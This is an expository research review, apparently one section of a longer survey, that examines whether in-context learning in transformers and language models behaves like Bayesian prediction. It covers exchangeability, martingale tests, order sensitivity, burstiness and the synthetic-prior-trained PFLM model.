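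This explanation is testable only if it rules out some order effects. If the switching probability is fixed at 0.1, the forecast probability of heads must be 0.53 after HHT and 0.66 after THH. If a model instead gave heads a higher probability after HHT than after THH, no switching probability below one half would explain it. An order effect supports the switching prior only if it has the direction and size the prior predicts.

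Networks can learn to predict sources that change. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained several kinds of network on sequences of 256 coin flips in which the coin's bias changed at moments hidden from the network. For two distributions of these moments, there are exact Bayesian predictors, which average over the possible ways to divide a sequence into segments. The best transformers and LSTMs came very close to the exact predictors on both distributions. On one of the distributions, every network they trained matched the exact predictor almost perfectly, regardless of its random starting weights.

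Feder and Urbanke's transformers, by contrast, kept using outdated evidence after a source changed, because sources in their training data never changed. In both studies, the networks behaved as the training prior implied. On sequences longer than those in training, Genewein and colleagues' networks fell further behind the exact predictor. Genewein and colleagues suggest that natural language resembles their data because topics often change within a document without an explicit signal, but they have no exact predictor for natural language to test this.

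### Which Bayesian conclusions survive

Some conclusions about Bayesian prediction hold for any data, while others depend on exchangeability.

| Conclusion | Exchangeable data | Ordered data |
|---|---|---|
| The best forecast is the true conditional distribution | Holds | Holds |
| The best forecast is an average over latents, weighted by their posterior probability | Holds, with independent draws given the latent | Holds, but the latent may be a transition table or a changing bias |
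| The order of the context does not matter | Holds | Can fail |
| The next item and all later items have the same forecast (the martingale property) | Holds | Can fail |
| Long simulated continuations show how uncertain the predictor is about the latent | Holds | Can fail |
| For a smooth prior over coins, the excess log loss falls as 1/(2n) | Holds | No general rate |

The martingale property requires forecasts for different future flips to be equal when they are made from the same data. The switching coin violates this, since after THH the forecast is 0.66 for the next flip and 0.52 for the tenth. The forecast for any particular future flip still stays the same on average as new flips arrive, because the laws of probability require this for any source. A language model that fails a test of the martingale property therefore lacks a prior over independent draws, but it may be Bayesian under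 another prior. Jayasekera and colleagues write that failures of exchangeability cast doubt on whether an implicit Bayesian model exists. This is correct for the models they consider, in which the observations are independent given a fixed parameter.

Simulated continuations can reveal a posterior that the predictor never outputs. A researcher samples the next observation from the predictor's forecast, adds it to the context, and repeats this many times. For the fixed coin after HHT, about 80% of long continuations have close to 80% heads and the rest have close to 20%, which matches the posterior. For the switching coin, almost every long continuation has about half heads, because the coin has each bias about half the time. A researcher who interpreted this as a posterior would conclude that the coin was almost certainly fair, although its bias is never 0.5.

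The rate of learning also depends on the source. When the prior spreads smoothly over all biases, Riechers and colleagues calculate that the excess log loss after n flips is about 1/(2n) nats. When the prior allows only a few possible biases, the excess loss falls exponentially with n. For the switching coin, some uncertainty about the current bias always remains, so the predicted probability of heads never exceeds about 0.72, however many heads come up in a row. For the fixed coin, it approaches 0.8.

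A slow, steady decline in loss is weak evidence that a model is learning a fixed parameter. Riechers and colleagues note that nested structure, such as matching brackets, can also make the loss fall as a power of the context length, even when all the sequences come from one source. Natural language has nested structure and comes from many sources, so we cannot tell from the shape of a language model's loss curve which of the two causes the decline.

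### Topics as a nearly exchangeable part of text

Some properties of a document depend little on word order. A page that often mentions storms, winds and hurricanes is probably about weather, whatever the order of its sentences. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) uses this to argue that de Finetti's theorem can help explain why language models represent topics, even though the theorem does not apply to text as a whole.

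They define topics using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard model of word frequencies. Each document has a mixture of topics, such as 70% weather and 30% history. To produce each word, LDA picks a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. The words are independent given the mixture, so they are exactly exchangeable. If a language model infers the mixture, a simple linear classifier should be able to recover it from the model's activations.

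The researchers first generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from five artificial topics, and trained a small transformer to predict the next word. In the easiest setting, the classifier identified the main topic of 82.8% of documents, compared with 87.0% for LDA, which has the correct form for these data. When the topics were more evenly mixed, the figures fell to 70.5% for the classifier and 79.6% for LDA.

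The next experiment used existing language models on real text, taken from newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles. This text has no true topic mixtures, so the classifier had to reproduce the ones that LDA inferred. The table shows how often it correctly identified the main topic from among 20.

| Model | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 62.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 62.6% | 87.3% |
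| BERT-Large, trained to fill in hidden words | 55.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |

The difference between the trained and untrained models shows that training makes topics easier to recover. But a classifier can reach 58.1% on the untrained model from the words alone, so the 5% expected from random guessing is too weak a baseline.

The evidence that the models infer a posterior is less convincing. On the artificial documents, the researchers also trained word representations directly for the topic task, without any language modelling. These scored 85.8% in the easiest setting, better than the transformer, so information about which words occur is enough to recover most topics. A control experiment provides some evidence that the transformer had learned more than this. When the researchers trained new classifiers on documents from other sets of topics, the transformer's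 activations were much less useful than on documents from the set it was trained on.

For real text, the classifier's target is the output of LDA, which ignores word order by design. The classifier's success shows that the models' activations contain this order-free summary, but not that the models predict words as if they were exchangeable. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues also distinguish their topics from the tasks that a model learns from a prompt. A model could accurately represent the subject of a set of examples and still make predictions that depend on their order.

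### Bursty data and the emergence of in-context learning

Words in real text tend to appear in clusters. A rare name may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur ten times in one. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether this burstiness helps networks learn to use their context.

They trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight images with labels, followed by a query image for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In bursty sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples, and so did one other character, so guessing the most common label was not reliable. In the remaining sequences, the characters were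 drawn independently at random.

On bursty sequences, a network could succeed either by remembering each character's label in its weights or by copying the label from a matching example. To distinguish these strategies, Chan and colleagues tested the network on two characters that had not appeared in training, randomly labelling one 0 and the other 1. The context contained four examples of each, and a network that ignored them would be right half the time.

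Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on this test but were worse at recalling the labels from training. Burstiness alone was not enough. With 90% bursty sequences, performance on new characters improved as the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and when the drawings of each character varied more. Most networks were good at either copying or recall, but those trained on data in which a few characters were common and most were rare did well at both. The character frequencies in that data were roughly proportional to one over their rank, which is also approximately true of words.

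Chan and colleagues' results require data that is far from independent, but such data can still be exchangeable, because examples can depend on each other without their order mattering. A bursty sequence, for example, is still bursty after shuffling. De Finetti's theorem describes such a sequence naturally if the latent is the small set of characters that the sequence tends to contain.

The results do not follow from the training objective either. In the main experiments, labels stayed fixed throughout training, so recall and copying gave the same answer whenever the context contained a match. The test sequences, with new characters and random labels, had zero probability in training, so Bayes' rule under the training prior does not determine the right forecast for them. Chan and colleagues therefore describe a network's preference for copying or recall as a bias and treat neither strategy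 as correct.

Chan and colleagues saw some networks move from copying to recall as training continued. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites further evidence that in-context learning can fade in this way, so a result may depend on when researchers stop training. It also finds that the examples within a context need to differ in how closely they relate to the query, or the network may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) confirms that burstier contexts improve in-context learning. In its experiments, however, burstiness only slowed the learning of fixed labels. Recall eventually reached the same level in every condition, so the two strategies need not conflict.

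Other researchers have tried to explain why burstiness helps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates it into how often a pair of tokens recurs in a context and how reliably the second token follows the first when the first reappears. Its experiments suggest that induction heads form only when both exceed roughly 10 to 20%, though the paper presents these thresholds as speculation. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form later when contexts are longer, and proposes that burstiness helps by bringing matching items closer together.

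Chan and colleagues' claim about architecture is also too broad. Their recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on new characters, even after an extensive search over settings. These networks were also worse than transformers at recall, so a preference for recall does not explain the failure. Yet LSTMs matched exact Bayesian prediction in Genewein and colleagues' coin experiments and outperformed transformers on Xie and colleagues' GINC prompts. In both cases, the latent changed from sequence to sequence during training, so the network had to infer it from the context to predict well. Riechers and colleagues' argument covers these cases, but not Chan and colleagues' test, where the characters and their labels were new and the architecture can make a large difference.

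## Does the model treat its examples as a set?

When examples are independent draws from one source, their order should not affect the prediction. The designers of a prior-fitted network can guarantee this by withholding the order from the network. A language model receives the order, so it would have to learn from ordinary text that the examples in some prompts form an unordered set. Tests with coin flips, random numbers and invented patient records suggest that language models learn this only approximately. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining errors refute the Bayesian account.

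### How a prior-fitted network ignores order

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In its attention layers, a token gathers information from other tokens by averaging:

output = (m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

Here vᵢ is the information token i supplies, and mᵢ is a positive weight that depends on how relevant token i is to the token receiving the information. Swapping two tokens changes neither sum, so attention alone cannot detect order. Designers who want a transformer to use order usually add a positional encoding, which encodes each token's position in the sequence.

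The original prior-fitted network has no positional encoding on its context examples. Each example's input and label share one token, because otherwise nothing would link the label to its input. The context examples all attend to each other, and each query attends to the context but not to other queries, so shuffling the context cannot change a prediction.

Averaging makes it hard to count repeated examples. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026) shows that making r copies of every item multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the average by r, so r cancels. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, copying every example also leaves the output of a whole network unchanged. Such a network must give the same forecast after two heads and one tail as after 20 heads and 10 tails, although Laplace's rule gives heads a probability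 of 0.600 in the first case and 0.656 in the second. The all-heads contexts in the background section are the extreme case, because they differ only in how many times the same example is repeated.

One extra token that is not part of the data can solve this problem. Suppose each flip has weight 1 and supplies a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails, while a marker with weight 2 supplies 1/2. After k heads in n flips, the output is

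(k × 1 + 2 × 1/2) / (n + 2) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

which is Laplace's rule. The marker's share of the attention falls as n grows, so it carries information about the number of flips. The opening marker in D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments let their networks add similar constants to their counts.

Full attention among the examples is also slow when examples arrive one at a time. Each new example changes the representations of all the earlier ones, so the network has to process them again. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the earlier representations stay fixed and the network can store them. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that causal networks need much less computation for this reason.

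### How a language model detects order

Language models learn to predict every token of a document in one pass, so they need a causal mask to keep each prediction from using later tokens. Because of the mask, the model can use earlier examples in a prompt to interpret later ones, but not the reverse. Swapping two examples therefore changes the representations of both, even without a positional encoding.

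In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with no positional encoding. The largest, with 1.3 billion weights, had a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) of 13.10 on a large collection of English text, compared with 13.05 for the same model with a learned encoding. Small classifiers could not predict a token's position from the first layer's activations, but by the middle layers they predicted it about as accurately as in the model with the learned encoding. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11, so the model was using their order.

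Haviv and colleagues conjecture that a model can compute, at each token, how many tokens come before it. The marker example suggests one way to do this, because if a token's attention is spread evenly over n tokens and the first is recognisable, the first token's share is 1/n, which determines n.

The result was the opposite for masked language models, which fill in hidden words and have no causal mask. Their perplexity was 147 without a positional encoding and about 4 with one. Removing the positional encoding therefore makes a transformer order-blind only if it also has no causal mask.

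A network that can detect order may still learn to ignore it, as Feder and Urbanke's coin networks did, because order carried no information in their training data. We need an experiment to find out whether a language model trained on text also learns to ignore order.

### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a company that has results for half of the 100 patients in a clinical trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. The generated results give the model no new information, so adding them to the prompt should not change its forecast for another patient, on average. If the forecast does change on average, the model is treating its own generated results as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

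A forecast that stays the same in this way has the martingale property described in the previous section. If a model's forecasts lack that property, they cannot come from any prior under which the observations are independent draws from a fixed source.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of data:

- flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
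- numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records in words, in which a disease has probability 0.7 for patients with a fever and 0.3 for the others

The prompts described the observations as independent and identically distributed. For the coins and numbers, the model read 20, 50 or 100 observations and generated 200 continuations, each half or twice as long as the observed data. When testing the martingale property, the researchers shuffled the observed data before each continuation, so their results do not depend on one particular order.

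They calculated three statistics from the generated values z:

```
T1 = average of z in the first half of the continuations
     − average of z in the second half
T2 = average of z_i × (z_(i+1) − z_(i+k))
T3 = width of the middle half of the parameter estimates,
     one estimate from each continuation
```

The first statistic detects drift. For the Gaussian data, the researchers also calculated it with squared values to detect changes in spread. The second measures whether a value is more closely related to its neighbour than to a value k steps away. Under the martingale property, both should be zero apart from sampling noise. To measure that noise, they generated 300 sets of continuations from a reference Bayesian predictor, and counted a model as failing if its statistic fell outside the reference's 95% interval. The third statistic measures uncertainty about the source, which should shrink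 roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

After 50 coin flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Models failed more often on continuations of 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after 100 observed ones, they failed more severely, and the flips kept drifting towards 1.

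The models did worse on the other data, even with short continuations. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with 100 observations and continuations of 50. GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference in other settings. With a mean of 0, the models often passed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

Falck and colleagues measured uncertainty only for the fair coin with short continuations, where the models roughly satisfied the martingale property. As observations increased, Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian reference's. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few observations. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral were closer to the reference.

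GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally performed worst, and they were the only models in the study with instruction tuning. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning made their behaviour less Bayesian, but two models are too few to establish this. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 coin sequences with random biases brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

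Falck and colleagues conclude that their experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

### A Bayesian who expects the source to change

They defend this test by arguing that the data are certainly exchangeable. The researchers generated the observations independently and described them that way in the prompt. The design of a clinical trial can also ensure that the order of the patients is irrelevant. The choice of prior over the coin's bias makes little difference either. With 50 flips, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours low biases moved the reference intervals by only about 0.0001.

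But both of those priors assume that the bias never changes. A Bayesian who suspects that it might change would also fail the test, as the switching coin in the previous section does. For that coin, long continuations give an average T2 of about 0.014 when k is 2 and 0.043 when k is 5, because neighbouring flips are more alike than distant ones. The prompt's description doesn't rule out a changing source, because a language model learned from text in which such descriptions are sometimes false. A Bayesian model that has only the prompt could therefore reasonably give some weight to that possibility, even though the researchers know that the data are exchangeable.

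Falck and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss Xie and colleagues' theory, in which each document comes from a hidden Markov model. They acknowledge that this theory does not strictly match the hypothesis they tested, because its observations are not independent given the concept. They reply that any predictor that learns efficiently from exchangeable data should approximately recognise that the data are exchangeable. This is plausible after hundreds of flips, but less so after 20.

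If a model expects its source to change, that explains some of the failures better than others. When it expects slow changes, older observations become less informative, so its uncertainty could shrink slowly, as it did for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. But expecting changes to be equally likely in either direction would pull its forecasts towards one half. It would explain why flips drift towards 1 only if the model also expected changes to favour 1.

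The Gaussian data provide a clearer counterexample. The model's forecast should have a variance of at least 1, the value stated in the prompt, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. Allowing for a changing mean would increase the variance further, so it can't explain why the numbers GPT-3.5 generated in one setting had a variance of only 0.71 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.74).

Falck and colleagues point out that a model could also fail on long continuations because small errors accumulate, even if each forecast is close to the Bayesian one. If a model has a 1% chance of making a serious error at each step, its chance of making at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. For this reason, the researchers focused on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on short Gaussian and patient-record continuations are therefore better evidence against exchangeable prediction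 than the failures on long coin-flip continuations.

### What order sensitivity costs in bits

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data. They ask how much log loss the departures cause. Let b be the exact Bayesian forecast, which is the same for every order of the examples. Let q_order be the model's forecast for one order, and q_avg the average of its forecasts over all orders. Their theorem is

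average over orders of KL(b ‖ q_order) = KL(b ‖ q_avg) + J

The first term on the right is the excess loss of the order-averaged forecast. The second, J, is the extra loss from using a single order. J is never negative because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Suppose the exact probability of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.5 for one order of the examples and 0.7 for the other. The average of the two is right, so the first term is zero and all the excess loss comes from order. That loss, J, is only about 0.03 bits, even though reordering the examples changes the forecast by 20 percentage points.

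The researchers tested two Qwen2.5 models on random sequences of 0s and 1s. After 256 examples, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight model. With four symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. To prevent very large losses, the researchers scored a blend of 99% of the model's forecast and 1% of a uniform forecast.

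The 0.020 bits is several times what an exact Bayesian predictor with a smooth prior loses by not knowing the coin's bias, which is about 0.003 bits after 256 flips. Together the two losses come to 0.023 bits, which the exact predictor would lose after about 32 flips. By this rough measure, the smaller Qwen model learned about as much from 256 examples as Bayes' rule would from 32. Its forecasts could also still vary considerably with the order of the examples. At this level of loss, a bound that Chlon and colleagues derive from their theorem allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between two orders.

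Most of the loss seems to come from the order of the examples. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the forecasts over different orderings, the divergence from the Bayesian reference after 256 examples was only 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger. They computed this KL divergence in the opposite direction, but the two directions give nearly the same value when the forecasts are close.

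With 256 examples, Bayesian prediction and the observed frequency give almost identical forecasts, so the results cannot distinguish between them. Shorter contexts are more informative. After four flips, the smaller model's averaged forecast was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian reference and 0.134 bits further from the observed frequency. Laplace's rule, which is also Bayesian but has a different prior, fitted nearly as well as the reference.

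Chlon and colleagues also looked inside the smaller model for a summary of the sequence that ignores order. They took the part of the model's activations that differs between sequences with different counts, and replaced it with the same part from another sequence. At one layer, this moved the forecast 88% of the way towards the other sequence's forecast, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. So the model represents the counts and uses them, although its forecasts also depend on order.

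Harder tasks produced larger errors. In one task, the answer was a digit that depended on another digit plus noise, and the smaller model's excess loss was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 bits after 100. When the answer depended on two digits, the excess loss after 100 examples was 0.318 bits.

The theorem assumes that the correct forecast is the same for every order, so it does not address the objection that the source might change. If order carries information, averaging over orders discards it. Neither Falck and colleagues nor Chlon and colleagues compared a language model with a reference predictor that allows the source to change. Such a comparison could show whether the order effects have the direction and size that a changing source implies.

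Both studies also used tasks for which researchers can write down the correct family of distributions and summarise the data in a few numbers. In most prompts people write, the latent task is something like a way of classifying complaints or a style of translation, rather than a coin's bias. No reference predictor exists for these tasks, so nobody can yet measure how many bits separate a model from the Bayesian forecast. The models are old as well, with all those in Falck and colleagues' study dating from 2023 or earlier and Qwen2.5 from 2024.

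### Where the order effects come from

To find the source of the order effects, Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers that the smaller Qwen model received, without changing its weights or the text. These numbers normally increase through the whole prompt. Restarting them at each example reduced the variance of the forecasts across orders by a factor of about 21, but slightly raised the average log loss, from 0.616 to 0.636, perhaps because the model had never been trained with such numbers. In a second task, where order mattered because the first example had a special role, restarting the numbers raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

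Chlon and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Without an encoding, reordering the flips changed nothing beyond rounding error. With an encoding, the variance across orders was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not the architecture.

That conclusion is too broad. The network without an encoding was order-blind by design, so the experiment could not show whether a causal mask alone can make a network sensitive to order. Haviv and colleagues' results show that it can. The variances also suggest that training matters. In the Qwen model the variance was about 0.005, thousands of times larger than in any of the small networks. An encoding makes order effects possible, but the networks trained only on coin flips learned to ignore it almost entirely.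 Qwen's larger effects probably reflect its training on text, where order usually matters.

*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) attributes order sensitivity to the causal mask instead. The researchers compared causal models with prefix models, whose input tokens can all attend to each other. Each prompt contained ten examples, and the researchers tried 20 orders for each question. The table covers the questions that a model got right by majority vote and shows how many of these it got wrong in at least one order.

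| Model | Attention among examples | Sentiment, five levels | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | Full | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | Full | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Full | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | Causal | 54.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | Causal | 58.4% | 19.5% |

The prefix models were much less sensitive to order even though T5 encodes relative positions, which suggests that the mask contributes to the difference. Xiang and colleagues also moved an example through the prompt and compared its representations at different positions. Their similarity was usually above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as 0.55 in Llama 2. However, the two groups of models also differ in their training data and objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask. Consistent answers are also not necessarily accurate, since Flan-T5-XXL was both the most consistent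 and the least accurate model on the sentiment task.

### Order effects in practical use

Order effects first attracted attention in GPT-3. *Order Matters* (2025) reviews early experiments in which reordering the same examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In others, language models given a bad order performed close to random guessing on tasks where a good order gave nearly the best known results. The review also reports that, in recent studies, order can matter about as much as the choice of examples.

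The effects are much smaller on other tasks. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the smaller Qwen model's forecasts over 16 orders on 1,200 exam questions, log loss fell by only 0.0023 nats and accuracy did not change significantly. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. The model probably answers such questions mostly from knowledge in its weights, so the examples have little influence whatever their order.

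Sensitivity to order can matter more for documents than for worked examples. Many systems retrieve relevant passages and put them in the prompt, usually in an arbitrary order. On 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages each, averaging over orders reduced log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) found in *Predictable Compression Failures* that the variation between orders grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. They used forecasts from several orders to decide when a system should decline to answer. In a test on 528 questions, the system declined 21% to 28% of the time and gave an unsupported answer in less than 1% of cases.

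Researchers were still working on order sensitivity in 2026. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that the order of the examples changes the model's answer on a large proportion of test items. It also cites evidence that no single order is best across models or tasks, and that models do not always neglect the middle of a prompt. One shared expectation, such as that recent examples are more relevant, is therefore unlikely to explain most order effects.

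Models that handle images are also sensitive to order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) describes an audit of 18 such models available in May 2026, including six leading closed models. The audit shuffles answer options, passages, whole documents and images separately, because a model may be sensitive to the order of one but not another. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of text and images matters too.

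### Training models to ignore order

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* compares three ways to make a transformer treat its examples as a set. The first shuffles the examples during training. The second adds a penalty when the forecast for the next item differs from the forecast for the item after it, which directly encourages the martingale property. The third, taken from prior-fitted networks, removes the positional encoding and puts each input and its label in a single token.

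On linear regression, where the exact answer is known, the last method worked best by a wide margin. Its network, with 0.2 million weights, outperformed versions of GPT-2 with 9 million, especially on sequences longer than those in training. Removing GPT-2's positional encoding also helped. But the new network differed from GPT-2 both in how it represented examples and in how it treated order, so ignoring order may not account for the whole improvement. Each context example in the new network attends only to itself and earlier examples, so with more than one layer, the design does not strictly guarantee that order has no effect.

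*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* later tested a mask that does enforce this guarantee and found no clear advantage. At the sequence lengths used in training, the order-invariant network did about as well as one with a standard causal mask. The causal network learned more efficiently from its training data and may have done better on longer sequences. When the training data are exchangeable, a network can evidently learn to ignore order well enough without a special architecture.

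Retraining a large language model with a different mask would take a lot of compute, so most methods adjust an existing model. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned causal models so that an example's representation early in the prompt resembled its representation at the end, after the model has read the other examples. They also penalised differences between the outputs for different example orders. This reduced order sensitivity on five benchmarks, including when the number of examples differed from training. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* gives reorderable items shared positions, which is similar to restarting the position numbers in Qwen.

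Averaging over orders requires no training. Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the context several times and use the average forecast. Ten examples have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the average has to come from a random sample of them, and each sampled order requires another run of the model. Even averaging over every order would not stop the forecast from changing, on average, after the model generated an extra example and added it to the context. Jayasekera and colleagues address this separately by using only generated examples that leave the average forecast nearly unchanged.

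## Sequence models trained on a chosen prior

Some models lie between prior-fitted networks for tables and language models. Their designers wrote the prior down, but the data are sequences, which the network reads in order. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, trained on Markov chains, are small examples. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) introduces a much larger one, the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM). Its training data contained no natural text, yet it learns to predict Wikipedia articles as it reads them.

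### A prior over artificial languages

Every training sequence for PFLM comes from a new "synthetic language". The term is loose, because these languages have no words or grammar. Each one is a small system of interacting numbers that produces a stream of bytes, the units in which computers store text. The program that generates them works as follows:

1. Draw a graph of 8 to 32 nodes. Each node holds a number between −1 and 1 and has two to eight parents, the nodes that influence it.
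2. Draw an update rule for each node, which computes its next value from its parents' values. The rules come from six families, including polynomials, decision trees and small neural networks.
3. Decide how often each node updates. Most do so at every step, but some wait 2, 4, 8 or up to 64 steps.
4. Run the system, usually with a little random noise in each update.
5. Write one byte per step. The first eight nodes supply its eight bits, according to whether their values are positive or negative.
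6. Discard the language at the end of the sequence and draw another.

Any nodes beyond the first eight stay hidden and act as memory, so the same byte can have different continuations at different times. The data are therefore not exchangeable, and in general not even partially exchangeable, because transition counts don't determine the hidden values. The latent task is the language, and an exact Bayesian predictor would have to infer the language and the current values of the hidden nodes.

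The slow nodes create dependencies between distant bytes. When Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich made every node update at every step, the total information that distant bytes carry about each other fell by 18%. They measured this on generated data, so the drop does not show how much the slow nodes help a trained network.

PFLM has 295 million weights. A quarter of its layers use ordinary attention over the last 262,144 bytes, and the others use a form that takes less compute and carries a running summary forward. It trained on 150 billion bytes from roughly 37 million languages. Training had six stages, with contexts growing from about 1,000 bytes to about a million, and fewer than 5,000 languages were at the full length.

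### Learning to predict Wikipedia

With its weights fixed, PFLM processed stretches of about a million bytes from Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. By the end of the context, its log loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte across the six languages, compared with eight for a uniform guess. These losses are not directly comparable between languages, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. A loss of one bit per byte therefore means about one bit per letter in English but three bits per character in Chinese.

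A model can therefore learn real language in context without training on exchangeable data or any natural text. Everything specific to English that PFLM used, including the spelling of "the", came from its context.

Some ordinary compression programs also predict text better as they read more of it, so a falling loss is not remarkable in itself. PPMd, for example, predicts each byte from counts of what followed the same few bytes earlier in the file. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared PFLM with such programs on six other kinds of data, in stretches of 524,288 bytes. The table gives the results in bits per byte, and its last column is for a predictor that uses only the previous byte.

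| Data | PFLM | PPMd | gzip | Previous byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Piano music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |

PFLM had the lowest loss in every row, so what it learned from synthetic languages was more useful than PPMd's counting. The advantage is about 15% on source code and speech, but very small on DNA, where guessing uniformly among the four letters gives a loss of only two bits. The comparison does not include the Wikipedia articles, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement on them PPMd would match.

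PFLM still predicts Wikipedia text less well than ordinary language models do, as its designers acknowledge. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, whereas ordinary models train on trillions of tokens. PFLM's only information about the world also comes from the text in its context.

### General rules or simpler patterns?

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also tested PFLM on numbers. When it read the numerals from 2 upwards, it learned to continue the count. It could reliably make steps with no carry by the time it reached three-digit numbers, steps with one carry by four digits, and steps where the carry passed through several nines by five digits. After 8,192 examples of three-digit comparisons, it picked the larger number 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when the smaller was 14/15 of the larger. The researchers compare this pattern to the human sense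 of quantity.

A much simpler method, comparing only the first digits and guessing when they match, gives nearly the same figures. If the numbers are spread evenly, this method is right every time at a ratio of one half and about 68% of the time at 14/15, because two numbers at the latter ratio usually share a first digit. The scores at these two ratios are therefore weak evidence that PFLM represents quantity.

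Its result on prime numbers has a similar explanation. PFLM read a sequence with a 1 at each prime position and a 0 elsewhere, and after a million symbols its loss was 0.28 bits per symbol. A predictor based only on how rare primes are at that point would have a loss of 0.37 bits. Ruling out even numbers would lower this to about 0.30, and also ruling out multiples of three would lower it to 0.25. PFLM could therefore reach 0.28 by learning a few regular gaps, without anything like a test for primes.

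PFLM's loss fell to 0.04 bits on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which looks harder because each term depends on the binary digits of its position and no two positions are correlated on average. The sequence contains only 152 of the roughly one million possible blocks of 20 symbols, so finding an earlier match and copying what came next would work well. PFLM did no better than guessing on the binary digits of π, which have no such repetition.

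### How close is PFLM to Bayesian prediction?

Nobody has measured how close PFLM's forecasts are to the ideal forecast, the posterior predictive. Its designers give the formula for the posterior predictive but do not compute it. Computing it would require averaging over every possible graph, set of rules and history of hidden values. Because the training objective favours approximating it, they infer that the network does.

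Of the general argument's five premises, the first three hold by construction, the fourth is untested, and the fifth fails for Wikipedia, which does not resemble a typical sample from the prior. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich point out that the noise gives every finite sequence of bytes positive probability, so the posterior predictive is always defined. But that probability can be extremely small. Even at the highest noise level in the prior, a node whose value would otherwise be 0.5 changes sign only if the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³.

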